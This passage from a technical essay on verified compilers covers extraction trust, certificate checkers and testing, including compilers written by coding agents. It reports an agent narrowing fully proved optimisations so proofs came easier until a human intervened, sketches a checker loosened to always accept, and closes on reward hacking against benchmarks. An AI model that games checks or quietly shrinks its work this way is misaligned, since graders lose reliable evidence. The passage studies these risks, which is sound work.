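    if check(p, a) then OK(rewrite(p, a)) else Error

In Rocq these are the same function, so any theorem stated in this form that holds for one also holds for the other. At run time, however, the upper version can call the allocator twice, check the first result and use the second, while the lower version uses the result it checked. A test would reveal the difference only if the two results differed and the second was wrong.

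### The may-return monad

The repair is to stop treating such code as a function. In the may-return monad, which Boulmé developed, the counter no longer has the type "takes and gives a number". It has the type "takes and gives a computation that may return a number". A monad is a way of chaining computations, so that a program runs one, names its result and passes it to the next. The counter example becomes:

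    run f and call the result a
    run f and call the result b
    return (a =? b)

A proof can use the facts that f may return a and that f may return b. These facts don't imply that a equals b, so nobody can prove that the program returns true. A proof of the faulty version of the register-allocation code would fail in the same way, because it would need the second answer to equal the first.

The only assumption about pointer equality is that if *phys_eq x y* may return true, then x = y. A false result implies nothing about whether x = y, because *phys_eq* may return false even when comparing x with itself. A compiler can still skip the full comparison when the result is true and perform it otherwise.

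The drawback is that any code that calls a may-return computation must itself become one, which would mean rewriting much of CompCert and its proofs. CompCert-KVX therefore uses the monad inside the checker for some of its optimisations, then treats the checker's final answer as the result of a pure function. Monniaux and Boulmé acknowledge that this is unsafe in theory. It could do harm if the compiler ran the checker twice on the same arguments and relied on getting the same answer, but they see no reason for the compiler to do that.

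The monad does not prevent every mismatch either. CompCert-SSA, another variant, needs a very large number to limit how long certain searches run. It declares the number as an axiom called *fuel* and binds it to a circular OCaml value that is its own successor. No natural number in Rocq has that property. The mismatch is harmless as long as extracted code cannot test pointer equality, because the code then cannot distinguish *fuel* from a large number. If pointer equality is available, a program can compare *fuel* with its predecessor and get true, although one can prove in Rocq that this comparison never returns true.

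Monniaux and Boulmé report a clean record for CompCert's axioms, but that record is weaker evidence for trusting bindings that an agent wrote while trying to make a compiler faster.

### What replaces extraction in Lean

Lean has its own compiler, which translates Lean functions into C. A C compiler then produces the binary, which also contains Lean's runtime system. *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline* (Dima, 2025) contrasts this with Rocq's extraction, which changes a program as little as possible and leaves optimisation to OCaml's compiler. Lean's compiler does its own optimisation and inserts the code that manages memory, so Lean's developers have more code of their own to get right. When Dima compiled Lean programs through a Rocq extraction pipeline instead, they ran about 2.5 times slower.

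Wang and colleagues list the Lean compiler, the C compiler and the Lean runtime in CompCert4Lean's trusted base, in place of extraction and OCaml's compiler and runtime. The port still uses some OCaml, because it reuses CompCert's front end and assembly printer. A C program goes through the OCaml front end, is passed to Lean as serialised data, goes through the proved passes, and is sent back to OCaml for printing. The code that converts the data is unverified. If it dropped a field of the syntax tree, the theorem would apply to a program that the user didn't write. Wang and colleagues generated this code from the extracted types instead of writing it by hand, and it ran without error in every compilation in their main test campaign.

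Speed creates a further gap between theorem and binary. The clearest definition for a proof is often slow to run, and the first version of CompCert4Lean was too slow to finish some practical tests. Lean lets developers keep the slow definition for proofs and substitute a faster one when compiling. It matters a great deal which of two attributes they use. For the toy compiler, a replacement taken on trust looks like this:

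    @[implemented_by compile_fast]
    def compile (e : Expr) : Result := ...

A proved replacement looks like this:

    @[csimp] theorem same : compile = compile_fast

With *implemented_by*, Lean does not check that the two functions agree. *compile_fast* could turn every expression into *push 0*, and the theorem about *compile* would still hold. The list of axioms would reveal nothing unless a proof ran the compiled code. *csimp* requires a proof, checked by the kernel, that the two functions are equal.

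CompCert4Lean's agents used *csimp* to speed up the compiler. One slow function built a graph of which variables cannot share a register. It updated an array and then read from the old version, which forced the program to copy the whole array. The faster function reads both entries before it updates either, and the proof that the two functions are equal is immediate. Wang and colleagues conclude that such replacements add nothing to the trusted base beyond the Lean compiler, which must perform the substitution correctly.

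A project must sometimes take replacements on trust. Lean's documentation gives the example of a function that compares two arrays by address first, and by contents only if the addresses differ. This gives the same result as a full comparison, but *csimp* cannot handle the unsafe operation that reads an address. Lean's own library also relies on external code. Jam (2021) points out in *Bypass lean functions with lean functions at runtime?* that adding two natural numbers in a running program calls fast C++ code, not the definition that proofs use. A grader can accept the library's replacements as part of trusting Lean, but should ask for a reason for each one that the project adds.

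Some projects avoid Lean's compiler. SampCert, a verified library for adding random noise to private data, runs in an Amazon product. Its developers wrote their own tool to extract the code, so slides by Lean's developers count that tool in the trusted base instead of the compiler.

### Attempts to prove the last step

CertiCoq is one of several projects that have tried to replace extraction with a proved alternative. Savary Bélanger (2019) describes how it connects to CompCert, so that proofs cover the path from a Rocq function to assembly. According to slides from the research network EuroProofNet, CertiCoq originally relied on trusted, unverified code for erasure, the deletion of types and proofs. The MetaRocq project, which defines Rocq's logic inside Rocq, later supplied a verified erasure procedure of about 45,000 lines.

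*Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau, 2024) built on that work. It presents a tool that does the same job as the ordinary extractor but is proved correct. Because OCaml has no formal definition, the proof ends at Malfunction, an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler, and everything after that must still be trusted.

According to the release announcement *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, the guarantee covers only complete programs without axioms whose result is plain data, such as a truth value or a list of numbers. Forster and colleagues show that if the result contains functions, even simple exchanges with ordinary OCaml code can give wrong answers or crash the program. CompCert depends on axioms and calls hand-written OCaml code, so it does not currently meet these conditions.

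Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Œuf*, check each translation instead of proving the translator correct. An untrusted tool turns a Rocq function into a syntax tree. A separate Rocq function, *denote*, turns the tree back into a Rocq function, and Rocq checks that it equals the original. For a function *max*, the check is a one-line lemma:

    denote(max_ast) = max

Proved passes then translate the tree into one of CompCert's intermediate languages, and CompCert's own proof covers the remaining compilation to assembly. The final theorem also covers calls from C code to the compiled function. If the function and its argument correspond to their Rocq versions, so does the result. Ordinary extraction gives no such guarantee about the code around it.

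Œuf accepts only a small part of Rocq's language. Users must rewrite recursive functions in a special form and cannot define their own data types. These limits would rule out a compiler like CompCert. The Œuf compiler is itself written in Rocq, and Mullen and colleagues produce its binary by ordinary extraction, so users still rely on extraction for Œuf, though no longer for their own programs.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the same family as OCaml, removes that dependence by compiling itself inside the logic. Its developers wrote it as a function, *compile*, in the proof assistant HOL4. The argument has four steps:

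1. A tool translates *compile* into a CakeML program P and produces a proof that P computes the same function.
2. HOL4 evaluates *compile(P)* by logical inference, which gives a theorem that the result is a particular sequence of bytes B.
3. The compiler's correctness theorem, applied to P, says that B behaves as P allows.
4. Therefore B, when it runs, computes *compile*.

The conclusion is about the machine code itself and doesn't depend on an extractor or another compiler. *compile* appears twice, as the function that HOL4 evaluates and as the program that this function compiles. Users must still trust HOL4, the model of the processor, the code that loads the bytes and handles input and output, and the hardware. They also need to know that the file on disk contains B.

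People disagree about whether this is safer than extraction. Its supporters argue that it removes a large amount of unverified code. Monniaux and Boulmé reply that machine instructions and calling conventions are hard to model correctly, and that thousands of OCaml users test OCaml's code generator every day, while a generator built for a few verified projects gets far less use. Lean users may soon have more options. The Peregrine Project is building a shared, verified middle stage that accepts programs from Lean, Rocq and Agda and can pass them to CakeML, OCaml or C. Only some of the stages before and after it have proofs.

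### Matching the binary to the theorem

Until such tools cover whole compilers, a grader has to check whether the binary executes the function in the theorem. The grader follows the calls from the binary's entry point to the compiler function, confirms that this function is the constant named in the theorem, and looks for extraction commands or *implemented_by* attributes that replace it or anything it calls. The grader also has to build the binary from the checked source, because a binary supplied by the agent could come from other code.

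Projects often have more than one version of the compiler function. CompCert4Lean has a diagnostic version that writes out the program after each stage so testers can compare it with CompCert's output. The correctness theorem is about a different function, *transf_c_program*. If the two functions compiled programs differently, the comparison could succeed without giving any evidence about the proved compiler.

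Wang and colleagues closed most of this gap with another theorem. The diagnostic version takes a component called a sink, which receives each intermediate program. They proved in *transf_c_program_silent* that the diagnostic version equals the proved one when the sink discards everything. The proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms. The theorem does not cover the sink used in the tests, which records the programs. A person has to read the driver's code to confirm that the fifth recorded program is the program after the fifth stage.

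## Untrusted optimisers with a proved checker

A verified compiler's binary can include unproved code, as long as proved code checks the output of that code. In the previous section's example, *alloc* proposed a register allocation and *check* tested it. CompCert uses this design for register allocation, and Axon uses it for almost all of its optimisations.

Compiler researchers call the technique translation validation. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) traces it to a 1975 doctoral thesis by Samet and credits Pnueli and colleagues with reviving it in the late 1990s. In credible compilation, a variant Rinard proposed in 1999, the optimiser also produces a certificate, data that helps the checker confirm that the output preserves the meaning of the input.

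### The soundness theorem

A checker is sound if it accepts only correct output. In Leroy's notation, S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and S ≈ C means that C preserves the behaviour of S:

    for every S and C:   Validate(S, C) = true  ⟹  S ≈ C

For a checker that also reads a certificate k, the theorem becomes:

    for every p, q and k:   check(p, q, k) = true  ⟹  q refines p

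Here p is the program before the optimisation and q the program after it, and q refines p if p allows every behaviour of q. The compiler then runs the optimiser, here called *propose*, inside a small proved function:

    optimise(p) =
        let (q, k) = propose(p) in
        if check(p, q, k) then q else p

The proof that *optimise* is correct has two cases. If the check succeeds, the result is q, which refines p by the soundness theorem. If it fails, the result is p, which refines itself. Neither case uses any fact about *propose*, so the proof holds however bad the optimiser is. As in the previous section, the *let* ensures that the running compiler uses the answer it checked.

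When the check fails, Leroy's version stops compilation with an error, while Axon falls back to p. Both are equally sound, but the fallback allows Axon to have a totality theorem.

Lean helps keep the proof independent of how the optimiser works. Axon's optimisers are *partial* functions, which Lean accepts without a proof that they terminate. Rinard explains that Lean proofs cannot use what such a function computes, so a theorem about code that calls the function must hold for every value it could return.

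A grader therefore does not need to read the optimiser or know who wrote it. Rinard read none of Axon's optimisation code. The agent suggested a new rule for deciding which variables to keep in registers, and wrote it within several minutes. The new rule made some programs up to 1.85 times faster. It went into use at once because the old one did not appear in any proof.

### What an Axon certificate contains

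Axon's optimisers work on three-address code, a list of simple instructions in which each one performs a single operation or a jump. As Rinard describes it, a certificate lists the observable variables and the types of all variables, and then gives:

- invariants for each of the two programs, which equate a variable with an expression at a particular instruction;
- relations between the programs, which pair each instruction of the transformed program with one in the original and list expressions that have equal values at those two points;
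- a path through the original program for each step the transformed program can take, which may contain one instruction, several or none.

These are the parts of a simulation proof for one pair of programs. In CompCert's hand-written proofs, a person chooses a relation that works for every program. An Axon optimiser instead produces a new relation each time it runs, and the checker tests whether the simulation diagram holds for that relation. Because the certificate matches steps of the transformed program with steps of the original, the result is a backward simulation.

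Constant propagation is an optimisation that replaces a variable with its value when the compiler can work that value out in advance:

    original                 transformed
    1:  x := 2               1:  x := 2
    2:  y := n / x           2:  y := n / 2
    3:  halt                 3:  halt

A simplified certificate for this change could be:

    invariants (original):   x = 2 at lines 2 and 3
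    relations:               n, x and y are equal in both programs at every line
    paths:                   step 1 → 2 matches 1 → 2;  step 2 → 3 matches 2 → 3

The checker first tests the invariants. Line 1 sets x to 2, so x = 2 holds at line 2. Line 2 changes only y, so x = 2 still holds at line 3.

The checker then tests each step. For the step from line 2 to line 3, it works out the new value of y as a formula, which is n / x in the original program and n / 2 in the transformed one. The invariant lets the checker replace x with 2, and n is the same in both programs, so the two values of y are equal and the relation holds at line 3. The observable variables therefore agree when the programs halt.

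Division by zero is a visible outcome in Axon, so a separate condition makes sure the transformed program cannot introduce it. Here the new divisor is 2, and the invariant shows that the original divisor was not zero either.

Suppose a bug had made the optimiser write n / 3. The checker would compare n / 3 with n / 2 and reject the change. If the certificate contained the false invariant x = 3, the two formulas would match, but the checker would still reject the change because line 1 sets x to 2.

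Paths matter more when an optimisation changes the number of instructions. For example, if the optimiser fuses a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, the path for that step contains both original instructions. The checker tests 31 conditions, including some on array accesses and branches. The driver also checks that the original program in the certificate matches the one it gave to the optimiser, because otherwise the optimiser could submit a valid certificate for a different program.

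### An optimisation that is wrong in general

One of Axon's optimisations moves constant assignments out of loops, so that they run once instead of on every pass. An early version assumed that any variable assigned a constant in a loop has that value throughout the loop. The following loop breaks the assumption:

    while i < n:
        x := 1
        s := s + x
        x := 2
        t := t + x
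        i := i + 1

If an optimiser took x to be 1 throughout, the code it produced would add 1 instead of 2 to t on each pass. Its certificate would have to include the invariant x = 1 at the line that updates t, and the checker would reject the certificate because the line before sets x to 2. Rinard reports that the checker caught the real bug this way, on a loop that assigned several constants to one variable.

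When a loop assigns at most one value to each variable, the assumption is true, the certificate passes and the compiler uses the optimisation. Rinard counts this as a strength of the design, because the compiler can safely use an optimisation that is unsound in general but right in the common case. A proof that the optimisation is always correct would have failed until someone repaired the optimisation.

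The same optimisation also produced correct certificates that the checker rejected. They led to comparisons with a constant on the left and a variable on the right, but the checker could handle only comparisons with the variable on the left. The agent eventually generalised the checker to arbitrary expressions, which required generalising its proof too.

### What the checker costs

Axon's checker has about 1,000 lines, and its soundness proof has more than 4,500. The optimisations total about 1,350 lines, roughly half of which generate certificates. The checker and its proof are together about four times as long as the optimisations, so the design is worthwhile only if it saves a lot of other proof work.

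Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, measured that saving. A coding agent wrote the same optimisations for Axon twice, once with certificates and once with full proofs:

| Optimisation | Method | Lines of code added | Lines of proof added | Agent's active time | Human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | Certificate | 42 | 0 | 18 min | 1 |
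| | Full proof | 549 | 4,348 | 5 h 58 min | 21 |
| Removing unreachable code and unused assignments | Certificate | 287 | 0 | 1 h 5 min | 7 |
| | Full proof | 734 | 8,158 | 8 h 11 min | 37 |
| Constant propagation | Certificate | 149 | 0 | 1 h 10 min | 15 |
| | Full proof | 1,079 | 6,131 | 9 h 40 min | 59 |

The full proofs took roughly ten times the effort. The checker needed changes before it would accept some of the certificates, and counting that work lowers the ratio to about four. Rinard regards the changes as work that later optimisations can reuse.

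The agent also kept restricting the fully proved optimisations to make their proofs easier. One version removed only three of the nine kinds of assignment. Another treated an assignment as unused only if nothing in the whole program read the variable. Rinard had to direct the agent to remove these limits. A correctness theorem also holds for an optimisation that does very little, so a grader who read only the theorem would not have noticed the limits.

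In all 24 benchmarks, checking the certificate took longer than optimising the program and generating the certificate combined. The fully proved versions need no such check, but the agent had chosen slower algorithms for them because those were easier to reason about. On the benchmark that took longest to compile, constant propagation with a certificate took about a tenth as long as the fully proved version, even with the check included.

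### CompCert's register allocator

Register allocation suits this design because checking an allocation is easier than finding a good one. CompCert's original allocator treated it as graph colouring. Each temporary variable is a point, a line joins two variables that the program needs at the same time, and each colour is a register or stack slot. Finding the best colouring is computationally hard, so CompCert used a complicated heuristic written in OCaml without a proof. A proved checker then confirmed that no line joined two points of the same colour, and that each variable had the right kind of location.

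This checker covered only the colouring. The code that moves values to and from the stack when registers run out had its own proof, and it used a very simple strategy that suited processors with plenty of registers. Rideau and Leroy wrote a validator for the whole pass so that CompCert could use better strategies without new proofs. It works backwards through the code and collects equations between variables and locations. Here is a correct allocation:

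    before                   after
    x := 1                   R1 := 1
    y := 2                   R2 := 2
    z := x + y               R1 := R1 + R2
    return z                 return R1

The last line requires z = R1. The addition makes this true if x = R1 and y = R2 before it. The line above the addition makes y = R2 true, and the first line makes x = R1 true. No equations remain, so the validator accepts.

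Suppose the allocator had put y in R1 as well. The addition would require both x = R1 and y = R1. Writing 2 to R1 makes y = R1 true but overwrites the value of x. x = R1 is then no longer guaranteed, so the validator rejects the allocation.

The only help the validator needs from the allocator is a map showing which new instruction corresponds to which old one. The validator also has to handle overlapping registers. On x86 processors, for instance, the 32-bit register EAX is part of the 64-bit register RAX, so writing to one changes the other.

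Rideau and Leroy's validator is 350 lines long, and its soundness proof is 900. The proof it was meant to replace was 4,300 lines long, and a separate proof of the colouring algorithm brought the total to more than 10,000. On CompCert's test suite, the validator raised no false alarms and found several mistakes in the more ambitious of their two strategies for using the stack. It added 6 percent to compilation time.

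They did not prove that the validator accepts every correct allocation, so it could reject a correct one. CompCert would then stop with an error. Unlike Axon, it cannot continue with the unchanged program, because the later passes need every variable to have a location.

CompCert's *Module Allocation* still uses this algorithm, which has checked the output of several allocators. Gallium's *register allocation*, by a summer intern at the INRIA research team behind CompCert, describes an experimental allocator that used integer programming to decide when to move values to and from the stack, and still used graph colouring to assign registers. The intern reused the validator but had to update it, because the experiment also changed the intermediate language. The new allocator gave mixed results and took minutes where the old one took seconds, but the intern did not have to prove the method itself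 correct. Wang and colleagues likewise added a new allocator of about 1,600 lines to CompCert4Lean, where a port of the existing validator checks its output.

### Searching for rejected certificates

When the checker rejects a certificate, the program misses an optimisation, but the rejection does not lead to wrong code. In his July 2026 study of automated testing and repair, Rinard used such rejections to find faults in Axon. A script generated random programs for 30 minutes, ran Axon's optimisations on them and recorded every rejection, with the optimisation responsible and the condition that failed. A coding agent then worked through the list and could change the optimisation, the certificate or the checker. The cycle repeated until eight rounds in a row produced no new rejections.

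The first generator, in the style of Csmith, produced 4,800 programs. They triggered 27 distinct combinations of optimisation and failed condition, 21 of them in the first round. The agent eliminated all 27 with 13 repairs, six to optimisations and seven to the checker.

Rinard describes only one of the 13 causes as an incorrect transformation. Axon's register allocator assumed that if nothing reads the result of an assignment, the variable cannot conflict with any other. It could therefore give that variable a register that was still in use, and the assignment would overwrite a value the program needed. The checker rejected the certificate each time, so the error never reached the compiled code. The other causes were faulty certificates, an unnecessary clean-up step that changed the program before the comparison, and a checker that was too strict.

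Two more generators then tested the repaired compiler. One rearranged the variables in programs from the first generator, and its 5,398 programs produced one new rejection, which led to another repair of the checker. The other added or removed code that never runs, and its 3,758 programs produced no new rejections. These results are good evidence that the agent had not merely fitted its repairs to the test cases, but weaker evidence about other kinds of programs, because both later generators started from programs made by the first.

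### Loosening a checker

An agent that has to eliminate rejections could take a shortcut:

    check(p, q, k) = true      for every p, q and k

With this checker, all 27 combinations would have disappeared at once, and the register allocator's error would have become a silent miscompilation. The soundness theorem is false for this checker, so no proof of it exists. Smaller changes can also make a checker unsound. Whenever a checker starts to accept something new, the soundness theorem includes a case that the old proof did not cover, and the agent has to prove the theorem again. A stricter version of a sound checker is still sound, because it accepts nothing that the original rejects.

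The largest of the seven checker repairs dealt with unreachable instructions. The certificates had no useful invariants for these instructions, so the conditions failed there. The agent made the checker compute which instructions are reachable and skip the rest. If that computation missed a reachable instruction, the checker would ignore any error there, but the new proof shows that the checker never skips a reachable instruction. The agent added 31 lines to the checker and 196 to the proof and its supporting definitions. The work took 79 minutes and cost about $44 at list prices.

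Across the seven repairs, the agent added 111 lines to the checker and 523 to the proof and supporting definitions, for about $110. The six repairs to optimisations cost about $31 and needed no changes to any proof. A grader does not need to review a change to an optimiser for correctness. After a change to the checker, the grader has to confirm that the soundness theorem has a complete proof and that no extra condition has been added to its statement.

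### What a sound checker does not secure

The opposite extreme has a one-line soundness proof:

    check(p, q, k) = false      for every p, q and k

In Axon, all three kinds of top-level theorem would still hold after this change. The compiler would still produce correct code for every well-formed program, but would never optimise it. The evidence that Axon's checker accepts useful optimisations comes from benchmarks, on which optimised code ran on average more than five times as fast as unoptimised code.

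An optimiser can also do nothing, since leaving the program unchanged is always correct. One of the campaign's repairs relied on this. An optimisation had been producing false certificates for certain loops, so the agent made it detect those loops and submit the unchanged program instead. The compiler had already been discarding the optimisation in these cases, so the repair removed the rejections without improving the compiled code. Another repair restricted the fusion of multiplications and additions to simple cases. Rinard considers both reasonable engineering decisions and found no evidence that the agent had gamed the tests. Even so, rejections can fall to zero because the optimisers have stopped proposing changes, so a grader should also count how many changes the checker accepts.

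The theorem doesn't cover speed, so an optimisation that slowed a program down could pass the check. Optimising can also slow compilation. Axon originally took about one second to compile one benchmark without optimisations and 103 seconds with them. An optimiser might even run forever. Axon's totality theorem would still hold for a compiler that hangs, because Lean treats a partial function as if it always returned some value.

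The checker also depends on the definitions of the languages. Axon's definitions do not match how the hardware rounds in the fused multiply-and-add instruction, so the checker accepts an optimisation that can change a program's numerical results.

Axon's register allocator had a similar fault. It put values in the register x18, which Apple's operating system reserves. According to Rinard, the machine model describes the hardware and has no obvious place for a rule about software, so a correctness proof could easily miss the problem. A test program revealed the fault by giving the wrong result, and the agent added an explicit check.

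### Why the seL4 team checks GCC's output

The developers of seL4 had proved in Isabelle/HOL that the kernel's 9,500 lines of C meet its specification, and they wanted the result to hold for the binary. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, reports that they compiled seL4 with CompCert and found the result unsatisfactory, because CompCert's semantics of C might not match the one in seL4's proof. The two are most likely to differ where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard to control the machine. If they differ on a single line of the kernel, the correctness theorems for CompCert and seL4 can both be true and the binary can still violate the specification. The developers therefore chose to check a compiler's output.

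A proof that the two semantics agree would close the gap, but it would be hard to write because Rocq and Isabelle/HOL use different logics. The form of the seL4 semantics would also require a separate proof for each program, which is no more general than checking the compiled program directly.

Researchers working on the seL4 kernel left the C compiler GCC untrusted and compared its output with the exact model of the C code that the kernel's proof uses. A decompiler translates the machine code into mathematical functions and produces a proof that these match a detailed model of the ARM processor. Other tools convert both the C model and these functions into a common graph language. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, then help to prove that the binary refines the C program. It does not matter whether GCC or the C model follows the C standard, as long as they agree about seL4. The C parser,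 the compiler and the linker no longer have to be trusted.

The method covered every function in the earlier proof when GCC ran at optimisation level 1. At level 2, which seL4 normally uses, it succeeded for most functions without loops. Staying at level 1 makes the kernel's system calls 15 to 20 percent slower. The proof leaves out assembly routines and direct access to hardware, and the team had to adjust some of the kernel's data structures to make it work. *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, a post on the seL4 forum, notes that CompCert also produced slower code.

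Unlike Axon's checker, the seL4 toolchain has no soundness proof for the whole comparison. Sewell and colleagues acknowledge that the toolchain replaces trust in the C parser with trust in the verification tool and in the step that loads the binary into the prover. The result also covers only one binary, so the team has to repeat the check whenever the kernel or compiler changes.

For a single critical program that already has its own proof, this is probably the better choice, and it could work even if an AI had written the compiler and proved nothing about it. It would not help someone who has to approve a compiler for programs that other people will write later. They need a theorem that covers every program, and a checker's soundness proof can be part of the proof of that theorem.

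## Tests of the parts that the proof takes on trust

A compiler proof covers the translation from one syntax tree to another, according to definitions that a person or an agent wrote. A grader has to check the parser, the printer and the processor model by reading and testing them. People were testing proved compilers long before AI began to write them, and most of the bugs they found were in these parts.

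### Random C programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output, a method known as differential testing. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output in advance, because a compiler is probably wrong if its program's output differs from all the others.

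The comparison makes sense only if the program has a single meaning. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases in which the compiler may choose, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. Csmith builds a program by picking constructs at random from a grammar. After adding each piece, it works out where every pointer may point and which variables the code may read or write, and it discards the piece if it could break a rule. It also wraps arithmetic that might overflow in functions that prevent overflow. The finished program prints a checksum of its global variables, so a wrong value in any of them should change the checksum.

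The first silent miscompilation that Csmith found in CompCert was of this function:

    int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }

CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC miscompiled a C function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`, where `x` is unsigned. In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer equal to 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1. The compiled code returned 0, which is the result when -1 is converted to an unsigned integer before the comparison. This bug and five similar ones were in front-end code that had no proof. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover such type conversions.

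Two more bugs came from an omission in CompCert's PowerPC semantics. For a function with a very large stack frame, CompCert generated the instruction `stwu r1, -44432(r1)`. PowerPC stores the number in this instruction in 16 bits, so the number cannot be below −32,768. The semantics did not include this limit, so the proof covered an instruction that the processor does not have. The assembler rejected the code, so nobody could have run a wrong program.

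Csmith found bugs in the middle passes, which do most of the optimising, of every other compiler tested, but none in CompCert's. After six CPU-years of testing, Yang and colleagues could not get the development version of early 2011 to produce wrong code. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that intensive testing with Csmith and a related method had still found no bugs in CompCert's verified parts. This is good evidence that the proof works. But Csmith's programs in 2011 contained no floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers, so the early results don't show how CompCert handled those.

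### Where the later CompCert bugs were

Monniaux and Boulmé went through bugs from later years, both in CompCert and in its variant CompCert-KVX. These are some of the faults they describe, in addition to the scope and bitfield problems covered earlier:

| Location | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Gave anonymous fields in structures and unions a slightly different meaning from other compilers | Different behaviour during initialisation |
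| Printer | Wrote the arguments of some multiply-add instructions in the wrong order | Wrong code, only if the program asks for the instruction by name |
| Printer (KVX) | Wrote "and" for the instruction "nand" | Wrong code for a rare pattern |
| Expansion of memory copying | Tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same, on four processor types | Wrong code without warning |
| Assembly semantics | Left registers off the list of those that a pseudo-instruction overwrites, on three processor types | Apparently none |
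| Assembly semantics (KVX) | Defined a certain load from an invalid address as returning 0 | None reported |

Tests of compiled programs can find faults in the printer and the expansion code, and random programs exposed the "nand" bug. Such tests could not have found the incomplete register lists, because CompCert never kept lasting data in the missing registers and its output was correct.

The lists still mattered to the proof. A function that calls no other function does not need to save its return address, and some compilers skip that step to save time. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that if someone had added this optimisation to CompCert for two of the affected processors, all the proofs would still have succeeded. Some pseudo-instructions would then have overwritten the return address, and the function would have returned to the wrong place. The invalid load carried a similar risk, because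 a proved optimisation could have relied on the load producing 0, which does not always happen on the processor.

*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* says that further bugs are most likely in compatibility with code from other compilers, the printing of assembly, and the pseudo-instructions.

### Axon's machine model against the processor

Rinard's July 2026 study of automated testing compared Axon's machine model with a real processor. A script generated random sequences of 6 to 32 of the model's instructions, taking two thirds of the constants from a pool of edge cases, such as extreme numbers and numbers next to powers of two. It ran each sequence twice from the same starting state, once with the executable version of the formal semantics and once on an Apple M4 Pro processor, and compared the final states. For the processor run, Axon's printer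 turned the sequence into text, which the script then assembled.

In 30 minutes the script processed 8,200 sequences. For 6,760 of them (82 percent), the final states differed, the assembler rejected the text, or the semantics crashed. A coding agent traced these failures to four faults and found a fifth while repairing them.

The 82 percent is not the proportion of Axon programs that go wrong. If one random instruction in ten triggered a fault, roughly 80 percent of sequences this long would trigger at least one fault. The sequences also combine instructions and registers in ways that Axon's code generator may never use.

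Three of the faults were in the printer, one was in the semantics, and the repair of the fifth changed both. Two of the printer faults came from hard-coded registers. For example, suppose the compiler wants to combine register x5 with the constant 15 and put the result in x3:

    in the syntax tree:   x3 := x5 and 15
    in the printed text:  and w0, w0, #15

The name w0 refers to the lower half of register x0. The printer always wrote w0, whatever registers the tree contained, so the processor changed x0 and left x3 unchanged. The same bug affected an instruction that stores the result of a comparison and one that jumps if a register is not zero. The faulty jump could make the program take the wrong branch.

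Axon's correctness theorem could not exclude this fault, because the theorem covers compilation only as far as the syntax tree, and the tree was correct. A proof about the printer would need a separate definition of what assembly text means, and someone would then have to test that definition. Axon's benchmarks had still run correctly, possibly because the code generator always used x0 in these instructions.

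The fifth fault was the floating-point comparison mentioned earlier, in which Axon's semantics read the bits of each number as a signed integer. Two negative numbers show how the order reverses:

    number    its bits, read as a signed integer
    −1.0      −4,616,189,618,054,758,400
    −2.0      −4,611,686,018,427,387,904

The integer for −2.0 is larger than the integer for −1.0, so in the model −1.0 was less than −2.0. The model also made 0 and −0 different, although the processor treats them as equal, and mishandled the "not a number" values.

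The proof could not detect this, because one of Axon's axioms assumed that the source language's comparison agreed with the model's, and Lean itself doesn't define what an ARM processor does. The processor compared ordinary numbers correctly, so most compiled programs would have worked. But if an agent had changed the code generator to compare the raw bits as integers, the new code would have matched the model but been wrong on the processor.

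This fault appeared only after the agent had repaired the instruction that stores a comparison's result, because the earlier bug had hidden it. The repair changed 24 lines of proof and restated the axiom, but left the main theorems' statements unchanged. After all five repairs, which cost about $19 at list prices, the script ran another 4,600 sequences and found no differences.

The study tested the parser with a script that generated random syntax trees, printed each one as Axon source text, parsed the text and compared the result with the original tree. All 13.77 million programs in the first round failed on their first line, a declaration of several variables. Rinard concludes that nobody had ever tried Axon's source printer with its parser. The first-line failures hid three other faults. After four repairs, two to the parser and two to the printer, 18 million new programs passed.

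This kind of round-trip test shows only that the parser and the printer are consistent with each other, so it would miss matching mistakes in the two. Rinard also notes that the test does not check how the parser handles malformed text.

### A reserved register and a missing rounding

Besides the five faults, Axon has two other known mismatches with the real machine. The first is that the register allocator used x18, which Apple's operating system reserves. Rinard writes in his original account of Axon that the agent's later check also rules out two registers reserved for the linker.

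In Axon's machine model, a register keeps its value until one of the program's own instructions changes it. The processor works this way, but macOS can also change x18 while a program is running. A code generator that uses x18 can therefore be proved correct and still produce programs that fail. The model could account for this by letting x18 take an arbitrary value after every instruction, but only if its author already knew about the problem. The random sequences are unlikely to reveal it, because they have at most 32 instructions and finish so quickly that the operating system will rarely interfere.

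The second, also mentioned earlier, is the fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds once when it computes a × b + c but which Axon defines with two roundings. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, a and b are both 1.01, and c is −1.02:

    rounding after each operation:   1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 → 1.02,   then 1.02 − 1.02 = 0
    rounding once at the end:        1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001

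When the optimiser replaces a separate multiplication and addition with a fused instruction, the result can change on the real machine, and a program that tests whether the result is zero can take a different branch.

C allows compilers to make this replacement, as Monniaux and Boulmé note, and the differences are usually tiny. They matter more for Axon because the refinement theorem promises exactly the same values. If the machine model had the correct definition, the optimisation would no longer pass the certificate checker. Rinard would then have to drop the optimisation or change the source language to allow either result.

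None of the five repairs dealt with this mismatch, although random sequences are well suited to finding it. The study does not explain why. The two definitions differ only when the product's rounding error affects the sum, so randomly chosen numbers may rarely reveal the difference. A grader should ask which instructions the generator covers and how often each one runs with values that could expose a fault.

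### Reward hacking

An agent is reward hacking when it gets good scores on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. For example, it might write a compiler that works on the benchmarks and on little else. This was a risk with Axon because an agent had written the whole compiler while checking its work against a small set of benchmarks. Rinard used the random tests to find out whether the agent had done this.

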